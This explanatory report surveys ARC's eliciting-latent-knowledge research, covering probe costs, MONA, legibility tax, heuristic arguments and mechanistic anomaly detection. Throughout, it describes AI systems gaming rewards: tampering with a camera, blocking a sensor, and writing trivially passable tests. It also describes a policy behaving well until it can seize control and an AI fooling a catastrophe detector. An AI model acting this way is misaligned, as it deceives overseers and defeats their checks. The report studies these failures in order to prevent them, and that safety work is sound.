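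A model writing a confession has the advantage that it can draw on the activations it had during the task. But the confession's honesty still depends on what the judge can verify. Suppose the SmartVault's AI confesses that it used an unknown property of transistors to corrupt the camera's memory. If the judge accepts this strange but true account 40% of the time and a false "all clear" 50% of the time, training rewards the lie more often. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might answer every question honestly and still reveal nothing about problems that nobody thought to ask about.

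### What the measurements add to the cost formula

The cost formula uses the cost of training a reporter (r) and the cost of each question (c), both as shares of the policy's cost. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the clearest values for c, which cover probes and classifiers. The table applies these values to 20 questions about each episode, assuming that reading an episode costs the same share as reading a prompt did in their study.

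| Tool | c | Computation added by 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with a moving average | 0.001 (illustrative) | 2% |
| Linear probe after an added question | 0.03 | 60% |
| Copy of the last layer, retrained | 0.0425 (illustrative) | 85% |
| Separate classifier | 0.25 | 500% |

Only the simplest probe is cheap enough for a developer to routinely ask many questions about every episode. But each probe answers only one question, so asking 20 questions would require 20 probes, each with its own set of labels.

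The other studies allow only a partial estimate. Karvonen and colleagues needed 90 chip-hours to train the oracle for their largest open model, which would cost $216 at $2.40 per chip-hour. For a policy that cost $1 million to train, r would be about 0.02%, far below the 10% that ARC's researchers hoped for. Asking the oracle questions could cost much more than training it. In the tests with secrets, the oracle received an activation for every token of the prompt. Reading a whole episode this way takes roughly as much computation as running the model over the episode again, which would put c near 1. Twenty questions would then add about 2,000%, unless the oracle could answer them together or read only selected passages.

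Prasad and colleagues spent $3,818 on rewards, which covered the questioning for most of a training run. Converting that amount into a share of the run's cost would require the total cost, so it doesn't provide a value for the formula.

### Why cheap probes leave the worst case open

A linear probe takes little compute because it only calculates a weighted sum. It works when the model represents a fact in a form that such a sum can pick out. ARC's hard cases include a predictor that represents a room as atoms or fields, where finding the diamond could take a long computation. The 0.1% in the table applies to reading a fact that the model already represents in a convenient form, so it can't be used to estimate how much compute finding the diamond would take.

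Production systems also keep running costs low by sending only doubtful cases to a stronger classifier. But if a plan deceives people and every classifier they can train, the developer has nothing more reliable to check it with.

Even if the model represents tampering in a simple form, the developer still has to find the right weights for the probe. In the probe studies, the weights came from labels that people or other models could supply, but neither can reliably label cases where the camera has been corrupted. Nobody has solved this problem, so none of the measured costs includes a solution.

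For some facts, though, an honest reporter might be a linear probe with different weights, which would take no more computation to run than the probes developers use today.

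## How much performance is lost by keeping only what the reporter can vouch for?

Even if the reporter were free to train and run, an AI would be less useful if its owner had to reject good plans. How much less depends on the rule for rejecting them. The owner could accept only plans that people understand, or accept any plan, even one they don't understand, if the reporter honestly answers that its plain consequences are safe (for example, that nobody gets hurt and the camera still shows what is there). ARC's proposal relies on the second rule.

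The two rules give different verdicts on Christiano's particle accelerator, whose design rests on physics that nobody can follow.

| Proposed accelerator | Accept only what people understand | Accept what the reporter says is safe |
|---|---|---|
| An incomprehensible design that harms nobody | Refuse | Accept |
| A familiar design with a radiation leak that people have overlooked | Accept | Refuse |
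| An incomprehensible design whose effect on the staff the reporter cannot determine | Refuse | Refuse |

### Accepting only plans that people understand

An owner who insists on understanding every plan can try to understand more of them. Paul Christiano suggests using debate for this in *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, an 80,000 Hours interview from his time at the AI company OpenAI. If one AI proposes the accelerator and another can find no convincing objection to it, the person judging has some reason to trust the design without having followed all of the physics.

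Christiano was unsure how far this could go. He imagined a judge who knows no calculus judging a debate between two quantum physicists, and found this intimidating. Debates between experts often help people who know slightly less, but he thought society had a poor record of bridging very large gaps in expertise.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns the demand for understanding into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by trial and error, credits an action with rewards that arrive many steps later. The AI can therefore learn a long plan that works for reasons nobody understands. MONA credits each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later, which the overseer must make without seeing how the action turned out. The AI can still learn long plans, but training gives it no incentive to pursue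 a plan whose steps the overseer would not expect to help.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this in three simple settings. In one, Camera Dropbox, an agent moves blocks around a grid and is supposed to score with only one of them. It can cheat by blocking a camera and then scoring twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces the test, calls it a clean analogue of sensor tampering. Ordinary training taught the agent to cheat because blocking the camera led to the second score, while MONA did not because it didn't count that later score in favour of blocking the camera.

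An AI trained with MONA also misses good plans that the overseer would not expect to work. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder, and people understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues present MONA as one point on a scale between finding excellent new strategies and having strong evidence that a strategy is safe. They do not recommend it for today's systems, because they think those systems can still do only limited harm.

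Kirchner and colleagues measured a related loss in mathematics when they trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check. The model got 60% of grade-school problems right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to answer correctly. They called the difference a legibility tax, and Kim and Lee (2026) start from their experiment in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*.

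Kim and Lee trained one model, the solver, only to get the right answer, then trained a second, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form the weaker model could check. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right and the translator 56.9%, so the rewriting lost almost no accuracy. A single model trained to do both jobs got 22.3%, though part of that gap may be because it did not reason through the problem before writing its proof.

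This arrangement resembles ARC's, which leaves the predictor unchanged and adds a component to explain what it knows. But the result measures only part of the performance loss, because the 56.9% counts all the translator's right answers, whether or not the checker accepts them. An owner who kept only the accepted answers would also lose any right answers the checker rejected. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check, and they trained the checker on problems with known answers.

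### What narrow elicitation lets through

Narrow elicitation is meant to avoid most of this loss, because the owner asks what a plan does and doesn't need to understand how it works. Christiano and colleagues imagine AI systems building a complicated factory in Tanzania. People may understand none of the machinery, but they can ask whether it is making tiny drones to kill them, understand the answer, and let the factory run if it isn't.

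The reporter has to distinguish the ordinary explanation for what people see from every other explanation. Christiano and colleagues use the example of a chair that looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. The AI may represent the world as constantly changing fields, with no single object for the chair. It should still say that this is the same chair if nobody has touched it, but it must not say that nothing happened if somebody swapped the chair for a lookalike. It doesn't have to explain the swap. ARC would even accept "it just happened by chance", because that is enough to show that the ordinary explanation is wrong.

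The rule reduces performance when the thing the owner is asking about was produced by a process people cannot understand. Suppose an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch. Christiano and colleagues don't expect a reporter to settle whether it is really a strawberry, because people have no exact definition of one. If the owner asks how it got there, the best answer may be that something happened that people cannot understand. An owner who wants to be sure would choose a strawberry picked from a plant, because its origin can be clearly explained. The plant grew from a seed taken from an earlier plant, and so on back to plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

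Giving up a synthetic strawberry would matter little, but giving up an AI-designed brain implant that restored patients' memories by controlling some of their neurons would matter more. ARC's list of things an overseer should want to rule out includes computers that control people's neurons, and a narrow question could not easily distinguish an implant that treats patients from one that takes control of them. The owner would have to refuse the implant until doctors understood it.

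Christiano and colleagues expect such ambiguity to arise only after something has gone wrong. But the implant case suggests that some valuable plans would also be ambiguous, at least for a while.

### The best of a million plans

A simple calculation shows how the loss in performance depends on which plans the owner refuses. Suppose an AI considers N plans whose quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The best plan is roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a million plans, this formula gives about 5.3. The true average for the best plan is about 4.9, but the formula gives nearly the right differences between cases.

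If the average plan earned $10 million and the standard deviation was $1 million, the best of the million plans would earn about $15.3 million. The table shows what happens when the reporter can vouch for only some of the plans.

| Plans the reporter can vouch for | Share refused | Best plan left, in standard deviations | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0% | 5.3 | $15.3 million |
| A random tenth | 90% | 4.8 | $14.8 million |
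| A random hundredth | 99% | 4.3 | $14.3 million |
| All below average; above that, half as many for each standard deviation | 19% | 4.6 | $14.6 million |
| All below average; above that, a tenth as many for each standard deviation | 35% | 3.4 | $13.4 million |
| All up to 3 standard deviations, and none above | 0.13% | 3.0 | $13.0 million |

Refusing nine in ten plans at random makes the best plan available to the owner half a standard deviation worse, while refusing only the best one in about 740 makes it 2.3 standard deviations worse. An owner who could accept no plan more than 3 standard deviations above average would do about as well by picking the best of 90 randomly chosen plans.

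More computation can make up for random refusals. If a tenth of plans pass, the AI can consider ten million plans instead of one million and find one as good as before. If the chance of passing halves with each standard deviation of plan quality, it needs to consider about 38 million. But if the reporter can't vouch for any plan more than 3 standard deviations above average, the AI will never find a plan better than that which the owner can accept, however long it searches.

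These losses are for an AI that plans without regard to the reporter. In training, a policy could learn to make plans that are easier to vouch for, such as ones that leave a wider safety margin or add a sensor where the reporter would otherwise be unsure. That might recover much of the loss when the reporter can't vouch for a good plan because of some small detail, but not when what makes the plan good also makes it hard to vouch for.

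Nobody has measured which pattern a real reporter would follow. When people have to understand a plan, the pattern is probably close to a ceiling, because a plan far better than anything people have thought of is likely to use ideas they don't have. When the reporter is asked about a plan's consequences, its refusals should depend less on the plan's quality, because it can be as easy to tell that a brilliant accelerator won't hurt anyone as it is for a mediocre one. Refusals would probably still depend somewhat on quality, since the most valuable plans may also affect more people, or affect them for longer, and so give the reporter more to be unsure about.

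### False alarms and "don't know"

Refusing a harmless plan reduces performance by the same amount whether the reporter wrongly labels it dangerous or correctly answers "I don't know". Suppose the owner asks 20 questions about each plan, and each question has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. Only 36% of harmless plans would pass all 20. The best plan that passed would still be about 5.1 standard deviations above average, compared with 5.3 if every plan passed.

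False alarms would reduce performance far more if most of them were about unfamiliar plans. A reporter trained on cases that people can judge might flag anything unlike those cases, which would limit how good a plan the owner could accept. Two reporters with the same overall rate of false alarms could therefore cause very different losses in performance. To estimate the loss, researchers would have to test how often a reporter flags the best harmless plans, rather than harmless plans in general.

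Even a perfectly honest reporter must answer "don't know" when the predictor is uncertain, which can also reduce performance. The predictor might be able to rule out harm for every plan that finishes within a year, but not for plans that take ten. If the best plans take ten years, the owner loses them. Sometimes the owner can get an answer by running a small trial or starting with a reversible step, but this takes time and doesn't help if the harm would appear only at full scale.

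Making the reporter less strict to save good plans is dangerous because the AI searches for whatever scores best. Suppose 10,000 of the million plans fool the camera and look better than any honest plan. A reporter that catches 99.9% of them still passes ten, and the search picks one of the ten. To keep the chance of picking such a plan below about 5%, the reporter could miss no more than one in 200,000 of them. If false alarms are random, the owner should accept a great many of them to get that reliability, because they lower performance very little.

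### When the highest-scoring plans are fakes

The calculation so far has assumed that the plan with the highest score is the best one, but it may be a fake. Suppose 1,000 of the million plans leave a convincing copy of the diamond on its pedestal, and each gets a score of 6 based on the footage. The AI without a reporter picks the highest score, so it chooses one of these and the owner loses the diamond. With an honest reporter, the owner refuses all 1,000 and gets a real plan worth 5.3. The owner is better off with the lower score, though a buyer who saw only the scores would prefer the AI without a reporter.

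Farquhar and colleagues observed this in another of their experiments. A language model had to write tests for a piece of code and then write code that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. The model trained with MONA got lower scores during training, but its code did much better on high-quality tests that neither model had written.

An owner should compare a restricted AI with what an unrestricted one actually achieves. If the unrestricted AI's best-scoring plans are mostly tricks, the restriction may not reduce real performance at all. The loss is greatest when those plans do work but the reporter cannot confirm it.

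### Can plain facts guide a powerful AI?

Once the owner has refused the harmful plans, somebody still has to decide which of the remaining futures is best, and that is not a straightforward question. For example, people might need ideas that nobody has yet to decide whether an alien form of life matters morally, and a narrow reporter could not supply those ideas.

Christiano and colleagues would leave such questions to people's future selves, through the chain of choices described earlier. This is a form of indirect normativity, in which an AI's goal is set by a process for working out what is good instead of a list of good things. Each person in the chain needs only plain facts about the next day. People later in the chain have had time to grow wiser, so they can judge matters that today's people cannot.

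Until then, the AI needs only to keep people safe and keep their options open, and it can use methods that nobody understands. It doesn't have to predict in detail what distant generations will value, since it can safely assume that they would object to having lost control of their future. If the argument holds, an owner who asks only plain questions gives up very little.

ARC assumes that keeping people safe and fairly happy is easy enough that the AI can do it while also pursuing complicated plans. It also assumes that people will accept AI systems that mostly wait for them to work out what is good, and in the meantime provide the basics according to present moral views. Finally, it assumes that the people in the chain are reasonable, and that both they and the AI can reason about the situation at least as well as ARC does in its report.

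How much an owner loses by waiting depends on whether the opportunity lasts. If the owner puts off settling a distant planet until people have decided whether its microbes matter, and the planet is still there, the owner loses only time. But an opportunity that disappears in the meantime is lost for good, even if people later decide they should have taken it.

Small mistakes could also add up. A chain with one choice a day for 30 years has about 11,000 links. If each choice had a one in 100,000 chance of sending the process permanently wrong, the chance of this happening at some point would be about 10%. Christiano and colleagues accept the risk as unavoidable, because people already shape who they will be tomorrow by what they do today. A person in the chain could also hand the choice to somebody wiser, or to a machine. These replies show that the procedure may be no worse than ordinary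 life, which isn't guaranteed to end well either.

### Can an aligned AI gain as much influence?

ARC's argument also requires an aligned AI to be about as good as an unaligned one at gaining flexible influence, meaning money and other resources that people can decide how to use later. If the aligned AI is much worse at this, people may be safe for now but have little say over the future by the time they know what they want.

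The argument for expecting the two to be equally good is that most ways of gaining resources work for any goal. An AI that wants to make paperclips and an AI that serves people can make the same investments and use the profits for different goals. Researchers call this the strategy-stealing assumption. If unaligned AI systems started with 1% of the world's resources, and people copied everything useful that those systems did, people should keep about 99%.

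The assumption can fail even if the two kinds of AI are equally capable. Suppose unaligned systems hold 1% of all resources and invest everything they have, while people spend nine tenths of their resources on living well. The unaligned systems then account for about 9% of investment. People are also easier to threaten. An unaligned AI could threaten to release a plague, but people could not make the same threat because a plague wouldn't harm an AI.

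Refusing plans creates another difference of this kind. If the quickest way to build a power station might poison a river, an AI whose owner asks about the river has to build it more slowly. Honest reporting cannot remove this loss, because the danger is real and the owner is right to care about it. But if people control most of the world's resources, they can forbid their rivals' reckless plans and enforce the ban, as well as copy the plans they find acceptable.

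### Manipulation that people cannot recognise

The most serious doubt about relying on plain facts is that someone could change what people want without doing anything that looks harmful. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who watches a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer who only wants there to be more paperclips. Five years later the person decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them. They have been healthy and free throughout, and nobody has lied to them. A reporter could answer every plain question about those five years correctly without revealing that anything was wrong.

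Narrow elicitation treats anything people don't understand as if it were chance, so the reporter cannot distinguish a clever plan to change someone's opinions from a random influence on them. It can still distinguish people who are safe for reasons nobody understands from people who are dead while the cameras show them happy.

Christiano and colleagues would rely on successful manipulation being rare unless somebody is aiming for it. Suppose the person might watch any of, say, 1,000 advertisements and has no preference among them beforehand. If 999 of them lead to a future self who thinks a world full of paperclips would be bad, and one leads to a future self who loves the idea, the AI should follow the judgment of the 999. Nobody has to work out how the one advertisement changed the person's mind, or even that it did.

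This remedy works only if the AI can say what would have happened if the person had watched something else. That is easy if the AI is choosing the advertisement itself, because it has already forecast the result of each choice. It is much harder if a rival is choosing, because the AI might know that the rival wants to sell paperclips without knowing which advertisements the rival considered. Christiano and colleagues hope that the AI could still reason about the alternatives in a general way, but they think it fairly plausible that this would remain an open problem even after someone solved narrow ELK.

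The remedy can also mislead. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people slowly lose their minds in any air that differs much from the air they evolved to breathe. If the AI compared many possible atmospheres, it would find people mad in most of them, so it would treat the sane person's views as suspicious. Christiano and colleagues would therefore let a good argument override the average, such as the argument that one situation is closest to the conditions in which people have always lived.

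That would make the AI cautious about anything that moved people far from familiar conditions, including changes that would have been good for them. If the AI could not get reliable answers about what would have happened otherwise, its owner would have to be even more cautious, perhaps by keeping people away from messages written by a capable rival. Christiano and colleagues suggest isolating people from some kinds of change, or agreeing with others to make changes slowly. Such caution could easily reduce performance more than all the plans lost to false alarms.

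### A good reward can still produce a bad policy

An owner who accepts all these losses gets a reward that favours safe behaviour, but the policy trained on it may still behave unsafely. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an agent only for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the training levels. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran to the far end. The reward was correct throughout, but the agent had learned to pursue something that coincided with it in training.

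The same thing could happen to a policy that learned from a perfect reporter. Suppose the developer could extract the predictor's knowledge of what people want, which goes far beyond narrow elicitation, and use it as the reward. The reward might remain accurate in new situations, because the predictor would still understand people there. But the policy is a separate product of training, and it might pursue something else.

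The developer can keep training the policy after people start using it, so that new mistakes lower its reward. This works for an agent that runs past a coin. It fails if the policy behaves well only until it has a chance to seize control, because every score before that moment is good and nobody can correct the policy afterwards. MONA has a similar limit. It removes the reward for long-term cheating, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could still cheat for reasons it had picked up elsewhere.

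ARC expects the techniques for ELK to help here too (see the first section). Christiano and colleagues also suggest using imitative generalization to learn what a dangerous agent knows without training the agent itself. People could then use the agent's knowledge without running a policy that has goals of its own. Neither idea has been shown to work, and neither comes with an estimate of how much performance would be lost.

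Narrow elicitation also doesn't cover the most direct question, which is what the policy is trying to do. Christiano and colleagues chose to ask about the outside world rather than an AI's aims, because people can agree on what counts as a right answer to questions about the world. A developer could instead ask whether anyone would come to harm if the policy ran for another year. A predictor that could foresee the policy's behaviour in new situations might know the answer, and an honest reporter would then give it.

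The owner can also question the reporter about each plan before the policy carries it out. In CoinRun, the reporter's answer would show that the proposed route misses the coin, and the owner could refuse it. The owner must then keep questioning the reporter for as long as the system runs, and gets no useful work from the policy when all its plans fail the check.

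## Can a model's behaviour be explained for less than it cost to train?

Nobody can yet explain how a large model produces its behaviour, so nobody knows how much computation that would take. ARC hopes it would take about as much as training the model. ARC turned to such explanations after failing to find a training method that always favoured the honest reporter.

### From training reporters to explaining models

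The idea goes back to the 2021 report, in which Christiano and colleagues considered penalising a reporter whose answers contradict each other. An honest reporter should avoid the penalty because all its answers describe the same world. But a human simulator can avoid it too, since its answers all describe one person's beliefs.

They therefore suggested examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. Suppose a reporter says that the diamond is in the vault at noon and still there a minute later. An honest reporter's answers agree because the predictor represents an object that stays where it is, whereas a human simulator's agree because people expect objects to stay where they are.

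Training could use this difference only if a computer could check what the reason was. "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence", published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2022, addresses part of this problem. ARC described the work as central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

### Heuristic arguments

The presumption of independence means treating two things as unrelated until someone points out a connection. A heuristic argument is an estimate that rests on assumptions like this, which seem reasonable but might be wrong.

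The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a small example. A circuit reads three random bits and outputs 1 if the first and second are both 1 and the second and third are both 1. Each pair has a 1/4 chance of being both 1s, so assuming the pairs are independent gives an estimate of 1/16 for the probability that the circuit outputs 1. The right answer is 1/8, because the circuit outputs 1 only when all three bits are 1. The estimate is too low because both pairs include the second bit, and anyone who knows this can correct the estimate without running the circuit.

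ARC believes that every surprising regularity in a computation has an explanation like this, not much longer than a statement of the regularity. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts this. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he recalls that he and his colleagues found short heuristic arguments for most of the famous theorems and conjectures they examined, but none for the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns grids of +1s and −1s and which mathematicians overwhelmingly expect to be true.

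An algorithm would use the explanations of a large model to answer questions about the model's behaviour. People would not read the explanations, which could be as big as the model and just as hard to understand.

### Doing well for a different reason

The Alignment Research Center's plan for using explanations to solve ELK is mechanistic anomaly detection. In the SmartVault, the developer would start with cases where nobody has tampered with the camera, and find an explanation for why the predictor so often forecasts footage of a safe diamond. According to the center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the explanation has to account for this pattern only in a weaker sense, much as a heuristic argument does, without proving that the diamond will stay in the vault.

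For each new plan, the developer would check whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast. If the plan corrupts the camera's memory, the forecast still shows a diamond, but for a different reason, so the check flags the plan even if nobody knows about the transistors or has labelled an example of the attack.

A new and honest way to protect the diamond could also look unusual. Suppose a thief brings a tool that appeared in none of the training cases, and the AI stops the thief with a new defence. If the check flags this plan too, the owner loses a good plan because it was unfamiliar, which is the worst kind of false alarm. An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi counted false alarms among the objections that worried them most.

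### Searching for an explanation during training

The developer has to find the explanation and then apply it to every new input, and both steps take computation. The Alignment Research Center conjectures in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* that finding an explanation is no harder than finding the model and running it. If so, a developer could learn the explanation in parallel with the model.

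The simplest argument that explaining a model should take no more computation than training it is based on size. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose an explanation of why it tends to use "happy" and "smile" together needs no more than 175 billion numbers. If developers found models by trying random settings, finding the explanation the same way would take no longer than finding the model. Real training improves a model in small steps, so the argument also requires that each small change to the model needs only an equally small change to the explanation.

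But an explanation can be larger than the model. The rules of the Game of Life fit in about 200 bits, while a pattern in its behaviour might depend on an object made of 250 cells. ARC argues that such an object matters only if it appears often when the game runs, so a search that used as much computation as the simulation should also find it. This is why the conjecture counts the computation needed to run the model as well as the computation needed to find it.

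ARC had found neither a proof nor a clear counterexample when it wrote this. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still treats the claim as a gamble. He thinks it very likely that every computation has a good explanation, but more likely than not that explaining an interesting behaviour is much harder than finding it.

Applying the explanation has to take little computation because it happens every time the system runs. ARC imagines a careful group of AI systems that investigates whether an output would be catastrophic. If this took 100 times as much computation as the model itself, checking every output would multiply the system's running costs by about 100. A developer could afford the investigation in training but not on every output afterwards.

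### Can a computer always tell two reasons apart?

Even a good explanation would be useless for anomaly detection without an efficient way to check when it applied. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* takes the hardest known example of this problem from prime numbers.

Fermat's test checks whether a number n is prime by choosing a smaller number a at random and dividing aⁿ by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. Most other numbers fail, but a few, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560.

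Primes and Carmichael numbers both pass Fermat's test, but for different reasons, just as a camera can show a diamond in place because the diamond is safe or because the camera has been corrupted. If an AI used Fermat's test to search for a prime with some rare property, it might return a Carmichael number instead.

Better tests exist, and they need not take much more computation. One of them halves the exponent repeatedly. Dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, as it would for a prime, and so does dividing 2²⁸⁰. But dividing 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, and 2²⁸⁰ is the square of 2¹⁴⁰. If 561 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 would be 1 and 560, so 561 cannot be prime.

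Finding the better test is difficult. Mathematicians knew Fermat's test long before they found stronger ones in the 1970s, and ARC knows of no automatic way to turn Fermat's test into a stronger one. Training might likewise produce a model that forecasts tampering without producing a check that detects it, even if that check would take little computation.

ARC guessed there was a 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms can be distinguished" was true and strong enough to rule out tampering. It also had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no efficient test could separate. If such cases occur in powerful models, spending more on labels would not help, because there would be no honest reporter for training to find. The developer would need another defence, such as sensors so well protected that tampering with them is harder than guarding the diamond.

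### Matching random sampling

For several years ARC had no standard for judging whether its explanations were good enough. In 2025 it adopted the Matching Sampling Principle, which compares them with the usual method of running a model on random inputs and averaging the results to measure its behaviour.

The average of the model's outputs over 10,000 random inputs is typically off by about one hundredth of the outputs' standard deviation. According to the principle, a suitable algorithm could be at least as accurate with about the same computation, using the model's weights and an explanation about as large as the model. In general, for a tolerance ε, the algorithm may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the model, and its mean squared error must be at most ε² times the variance of the output.

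The algorithm also has to be "mechanistic", meaning that it never assumes that inputs it hasn't examined resemble those it has. ARC has no formal definition of this, but it does rule out cheating by writing the right average into the explanation. The algorithm must answer questions chosen at random after the explanation is fixed, so a single memorised number would not help.

ARC wants to beat sampling mainly because sampling gives almost no information about rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a one in a million chance. If the model's structure shows that they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million samples in total, while observing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

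The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates a mechanistic estimate with the Liouville function, λ. It equals +1 if a number has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. So λ(10) is +1, because 10 = 2 × 5, and λ(12) is −1, because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion).

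Suppose someone works out λ for 100 of these numbers and the results add up to 10. A sampling estimate is 10 divided by 100, or 0.1, on the assumption that the other numbers are similar. A mechanistic estimate uses two heuristic assumptions, that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are unrelated. Under these assumptions, the 100 results provide no information about the rest, so the estimate is 10 divided by 2³⁰, or about 0.00000001.

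If the assumptions hold, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, so the mechanistic estimate is off by about that much. The sampling estimate is typically off by 0.1, more than 3,000 times as much. If the values turned out to be related, the mechanistic estimate could be badly wrong. ARC claims that the relationship would have an explanation, which someone could give to the algorithm as advice.

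### A tax of 100%

The basic principle requires only that an explanation exists, but a developer also has to find it. ARC therefore has a second version, "train and explain", in which one algorithm trains the model while another monitors the training and builds the explanation. The second algorithm's running time must be at most proportional to the training time. If the two take equally long, ARC counts this as a 100% alignment tax and calls it "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe."

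This is far more than the 10% or so that ARC's researchers had hoped a reporter would add. If the benchmark takes a million chip-hours to train, training and explaining it would take two million. An explanation that took five times as long as training would also count as "proportional", and the tax would then be 500%.

Using the explanation takes further computation. If the developer trains the model to lower the estimated chance of catastrophe, and making these estimates throughout training takes as much computation as ordinary training, the total would be three million chip-hours.

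### What ARC has shown for random networks

The clearest results so far concern multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple neural networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated the average output of randomly weighted MLPs without running them on any inputs (*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, 2026).

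Their algorithm summarises the values in each layer by their averages, how pairs of units vary together, and how far the values depart from a bell curve. It uses the weights to calculate these statistics for each layer from those of the layer before, until it reaches the output. Tracking more statistics takes more computation but usually gives a better estimate.

They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and high enough accuracy, sampling takes more computation by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers a mathematically convenient kind of unit. In experiments on networks 256 units wide with more ordinary units, the advantage over sampling depended on the number of layers.

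| Hidden layers | The best algorithms compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better for the same computation |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse than sampling when the algorithms tracked the most statistics |

The algorithm also had a large advantage over random sampling for rare events. In networks with four hidden layers, it used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. Its typical error was under 30% for events with a chance of about one in 570,000, which that many samples would almost always miss.

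These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms often take longer than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised them for real hardware. Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a small network to copy another. This worked, but took slightly more computation than ordinary training to reach the same result.

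The most important limit is that the weights were random. Training can make particular relationships between many units matter a great deal, including ones that the algorithm ignores. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step would be a method for updating the algorithm's advice each time training changes the model, which ARC expects to be much harder. By late 2025, ARC had made progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer where training changes only the final weights, but it had no complete method even for those.

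Wu and colleagues don't know whether any such method can match sampling in very deep networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, again for random networks.

### Why ARC wants to watch training

A developer might prefer to train a model as usual and explain its behaviour afterwards, if at all. ARC thinks explaining it afterwards could be impossible in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe that people can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, studying them would reveal no more than running the model.

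ARC's way around this is to update the explanation as training adds structure to the model. Whenever the model learns a fact, the explanation should gain the same fact. Suppose the model learns that a chemical makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer. When the model proposes using the chemical, an estimate based on the explanation could count the damage, even if no person knows about it.

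Ordinary training isn't designed to scramble anything, so the finished weights might be enough to explain the model's behaviour in practice. But a developer who relied on this would give up ARC's aim of finding a method that works however the model thinks.

Watching training from the start could be expensive for companies that build new products on old models. Matolcsi thought that if ARC brought its method to a company that no longer trained models from scratch, ARC might have to ask the company to train a new one.

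Suppose the company already has a base model that took a million chip-hours to train, and plans to use 100,000 more to adapt it. Training and adapting a new base model would take 1.1 million chip-hours. If explaining each stage takes as much compute as the stage itself, that adds another 1.1 million, for a total of 2.2 million instead of 100,000.

### The "manageable alignment tax"

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by one ARC researcher writing in a personal capacity, combines these ideas into a plan. The developer records structure during training, uses it to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and trains the model until the estimate is acceptably low. If everything works, the result would be an aligned system with "a manageable alignment tax." The account gives no figure for the tax, and most parts of the plan are at an early stage.

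| Ingredient | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Estimates for many kinds of computation | Extensions to other designs, such as the transformers behind today's language models |
| A way to turn a model's structure into advice | A single non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
| A way to handle real-world inputs | Most of the work, since ARC has spent little time on concrete problems |
| A mathematical function that scores outcomes | Recent work of any kind; the researcher thinks this is the most neglected part |
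| Mechanistic anomaly detection (optional) | A precise conjecture, and any serious evidence for one |

Accounting for real inputs could add to the cost. The developer can't learn from a model's weights how often people ask for help with homework, so it has to measure this by sampling real requests. ARC accepts sampling here because people's requests haven't been optimised to fool the developer, whereas training might have optimised the model to do so. The developer would still need to build a description of the inputs, and if that description were a large neural network, it might need an explanation too.

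ARC has mostly put off work on anomaly detection while it studies why models perform well at all. The researcher could not say how anomaly detection would work, and doubted that anyone else at ARC could.

The plan estimates how often a catastrophe detector would raise an alarm, but an AI smarter than the detector might learn to fool it. ARC had hoped to catch this with anomaly detection. Without that, knowing how much compute the plan needs is less useful. If the SmartVault's detector judged only by the camera, an owner who spent all the required compute might get an excellent estimate of how often the footage will show an empty pedestal, and still not know how often the diamond will be gone. So even if the other four ingredients take little enough compute to be practical, ELK might remain unsolved.

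### Could the search for explanations run over budget?

Matolcsi describes the budget for finding explanations as a percentage of the model's training computation. His main objection is that the search could waste this budget working out things the model never learned. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. Deriving both facts from gravity would be a better explanation, so a search that rewards better explanations might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's physics before it established whether the model was deceiving anyone.

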